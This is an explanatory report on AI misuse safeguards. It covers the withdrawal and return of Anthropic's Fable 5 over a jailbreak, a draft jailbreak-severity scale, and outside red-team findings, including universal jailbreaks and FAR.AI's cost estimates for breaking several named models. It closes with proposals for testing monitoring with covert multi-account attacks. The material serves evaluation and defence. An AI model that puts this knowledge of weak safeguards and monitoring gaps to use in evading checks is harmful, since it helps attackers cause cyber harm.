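Safeguards are likely to miss the same attacks if the developer trains them on the same examples or if they all rely on the same evidence. GTG-1002's cover story might fool both a model and a text monitor, since both rely on the attacker's account of the job. Calling the target's owner is less likely to fail in the same way.

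An evaluator can measure how much the safeguards overlap by letting each attack continue in a sandbox after the first block and recording which layers would have stopped it. Normally the first block ends the attempt, so nobody learns whether the other layers would have worked. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers and outside researchers are exploring how to estimate the remaining risk from such tests, for safeguards singly and in combination.

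Safeguards that score well on known attacks may still miss others. Fable 5.1's classifiers got top marks on Anthropic's own set of harmful cyber requests, but the company doesn't expect them to be perfectly robust. If every new version passes a test, developers also can't use that test to tell whether the next version is better.

### Why Anthropic withdrew Fable 5

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after its release because export controls imposed in June barred all foreign nationals from using the model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The controls followed Amazon's report of a narrow jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, and the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model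 to read some code and fix its flaws.

The public explanation comes mostly from Anthropic, though the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* also traces the decision to Amazon's report. Anthropic argued that no known safeguard stops every jailbreak, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

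The later comparison with weaker models supports Anthropic's view of this jailbreak, but the government had some reason to want an independent check. Anthropic had an interest in calling the finding minor, and it first said only that the model had found simple, known flaws. It added in a fuller account at the end of June that the model had also written code to exploit one of them. A quick test on other models could have settled most of this before anyone cut off access.

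The main technical change before Fable 5 returned on 1 July was a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the original safeguards were already strong when the government acted, and the new classifier fixed one weakness but caused more false alarms.

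Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It said it would tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share its fixes for independent testing. It was setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, and opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit jailbreaks of Fable 5.

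### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The two sides had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System has done this for software flaws for years. In July, Anthropic published a draft equivalent for jailbreaks, the *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has four axes.

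| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing that existing tools don't provide | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning it into an attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
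| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The evaluator adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

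Evaluators can use their judgement to raise the provisional level but not to lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has produced a dangerous new flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the technique becomes more dangerous when combined with another. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a basic database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

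Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model find the flaw that month, when, in Anthropic's example, no other tool or model could, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. If someone used a jailbreak to get a model to find the same flaw today, the capability gain and the CJS level would both be zero, because every scanner already detects it.

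The scale therefore measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools, rather than how dangerous the resulting attack is. This makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but scores will fall as other models improve, even if attacks become more common. If existing tools include rival models that help attackers only after an easy jailbreak, one company's weak safeguards would also lower the severity scores for jailbreaks of every other company's models.

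The rule on judgement prevents a company from calculating a high score and then dismissing it, but the company could still score the axes too low. A zero for capability gain ends the calculation. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would presumably have scored at or near zero. A government would want someone other than Anthropic to confirm that, ideally by giving the same task to other models.

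Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical (CJS-4) jailbreak for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. This does not rule out undiscovered CJS-4 jailbreaks, or known ones one level lower. OpenAI is also working with industry partners on a common rating system.

### What outside testers have found

Government testers have needed more and more time to break safeguards, but they have usually succeeded. They look especially for a *universal jailbreak*, one technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that AISI's testers found one within minutes for one generation of a model but needed several hours for the next, about 40 times as long. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

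In the spring of 2026, AISI's expert testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long agent sessions. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes what may be the same test, in which AISI took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Six hours of work is a serious obstacle for someone who is just curious, but not for a criminal group that can reuse the jailbreak for weeks.

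OpenAI then added activation classifiers and better protection against universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. In July, the non-profit research group FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and models from three other companies under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's automated toolkit. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as cyber or chemical weapons.

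The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Grok 4.5 was the weakest. A jailbreak that worked across every field cost $58, and one for cyber alone cost $24.

The large gap matters more than the exact prices, which assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's tools. FAR.AI also held some attacks back, and found that an expert could discover about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. Even $14,000 isn't much to a state-backed group or a successful extortion gang, and an attacker who can do the job with Grok has no reason to pay to break Fable.

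Fable has had the most published testing. Before its launch, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The table shows results from a public bounty programme for Fable 5, reported by SC Media, and from three outside tests of Fable 5.1, reported in Anthropic's September system card.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
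|---|---|---|
| Public bounty programme | About 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that worked only on a specific task |
| Trajectory Labs | Over 6,500 requests in about 74 hours | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone; four with a weaker model's help |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | Nothing that an attacker could weaponise |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker | 24 coding scenarios and 200 questions | No working exploit; useful answers to two questions |

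These are strong results. None of 10a Labs' 6,700 prompts succeeded, which would put the true success rate below about one in 2,200, with 95% confidence, if the prompts were a random sample of what attackers will try. But attackers don't choose prompts at random, and they keep going when something nearly works. The bounty programme is better evidence of how the safeguards hold up against such attackers, because it was open to many people with different ideas, and they needed an average of about 500 hours to find each narrow jailbreak.

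The four exploits in Trajectory Labs' test are harder to interpret. Anthropic's review concluded that its policy allowed the individual requests and that the weaker model had supplied the critical steps in every case. Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well without Fable, which it could check by giving the same tasks to the weaker model alone. If the weaker model failed, Fable would have contributed to a working attack even though the safeguards had applied the policy correctly. Evaluators should therefore judge a test by whether the stated harm occurred, not by whether each reply followed the policy.

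Anthropic hired the contractors and published their findings itself, so FAR.AI's test is more independent. It is reassuring that both agreed on Fable's strength, although FAR.AI tested Fable 5 and the contractors tested the later version. None of these tests covers what a state-backed group could do with months of preparation.

### Which claims outsiders can check

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, divides current safeguards into five practices. The public evidence for them is very uneven.

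| Practice | What outsiders can check | What rests mainly on the provider's word |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | How well a released model attacks, as AISI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro | What the developer removed, and how the model would have performed otherwise |
| Training after the initial stage, for example to refuse | Whether the public model refuses a harmful request | How much of the protection comes from the model and how much from its classifiers |
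| Monitoring | Whether live classifiers block test attacks | How many real attacks the provider misses, and how soon it stops the rest |
| Access control | The published entry rules | How many dishonest applicants get in, and how many members misuse their access |
| Tests before release | Published methods and results, and some independent tests | Unpublished tests, and whether a bad result would have stopped the release |

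The strongest evidence is about live refusals and blocks, because anyone with an account and permission to test can try to get past them. There is much less evidence about how well monitoring detects attacks that span several accounts or days. Published studies show that such monitoring can work on simulated traffic, but providers rarely disclose how long a real attacker went unnoticed. Anthropic didn't disclose this even in its detailed account of GTG-1002.

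The same problem affects companies' broader promises. Twelve companies published safety frameworks in 2025, but they didn't always follow through, and outsiders had difficulty checking whether they had. These findings come from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence, as summarised in the Australian government's *Second key update*.

Filling these gaps requires tests other than jailbreaks. With the provider's permission, an institute such as AISI could apply for verified access with a convincing but false company record and see whether the application succeeds. It could also run a slow, harmless imitation of an attack against its own practice network, using several accounts that the provider's investigators don't know about. The provider would then have to report when it first noticed the activity, how many of the accounts it linked, and how far the simulated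 attack had got by the time it closed the accounts.
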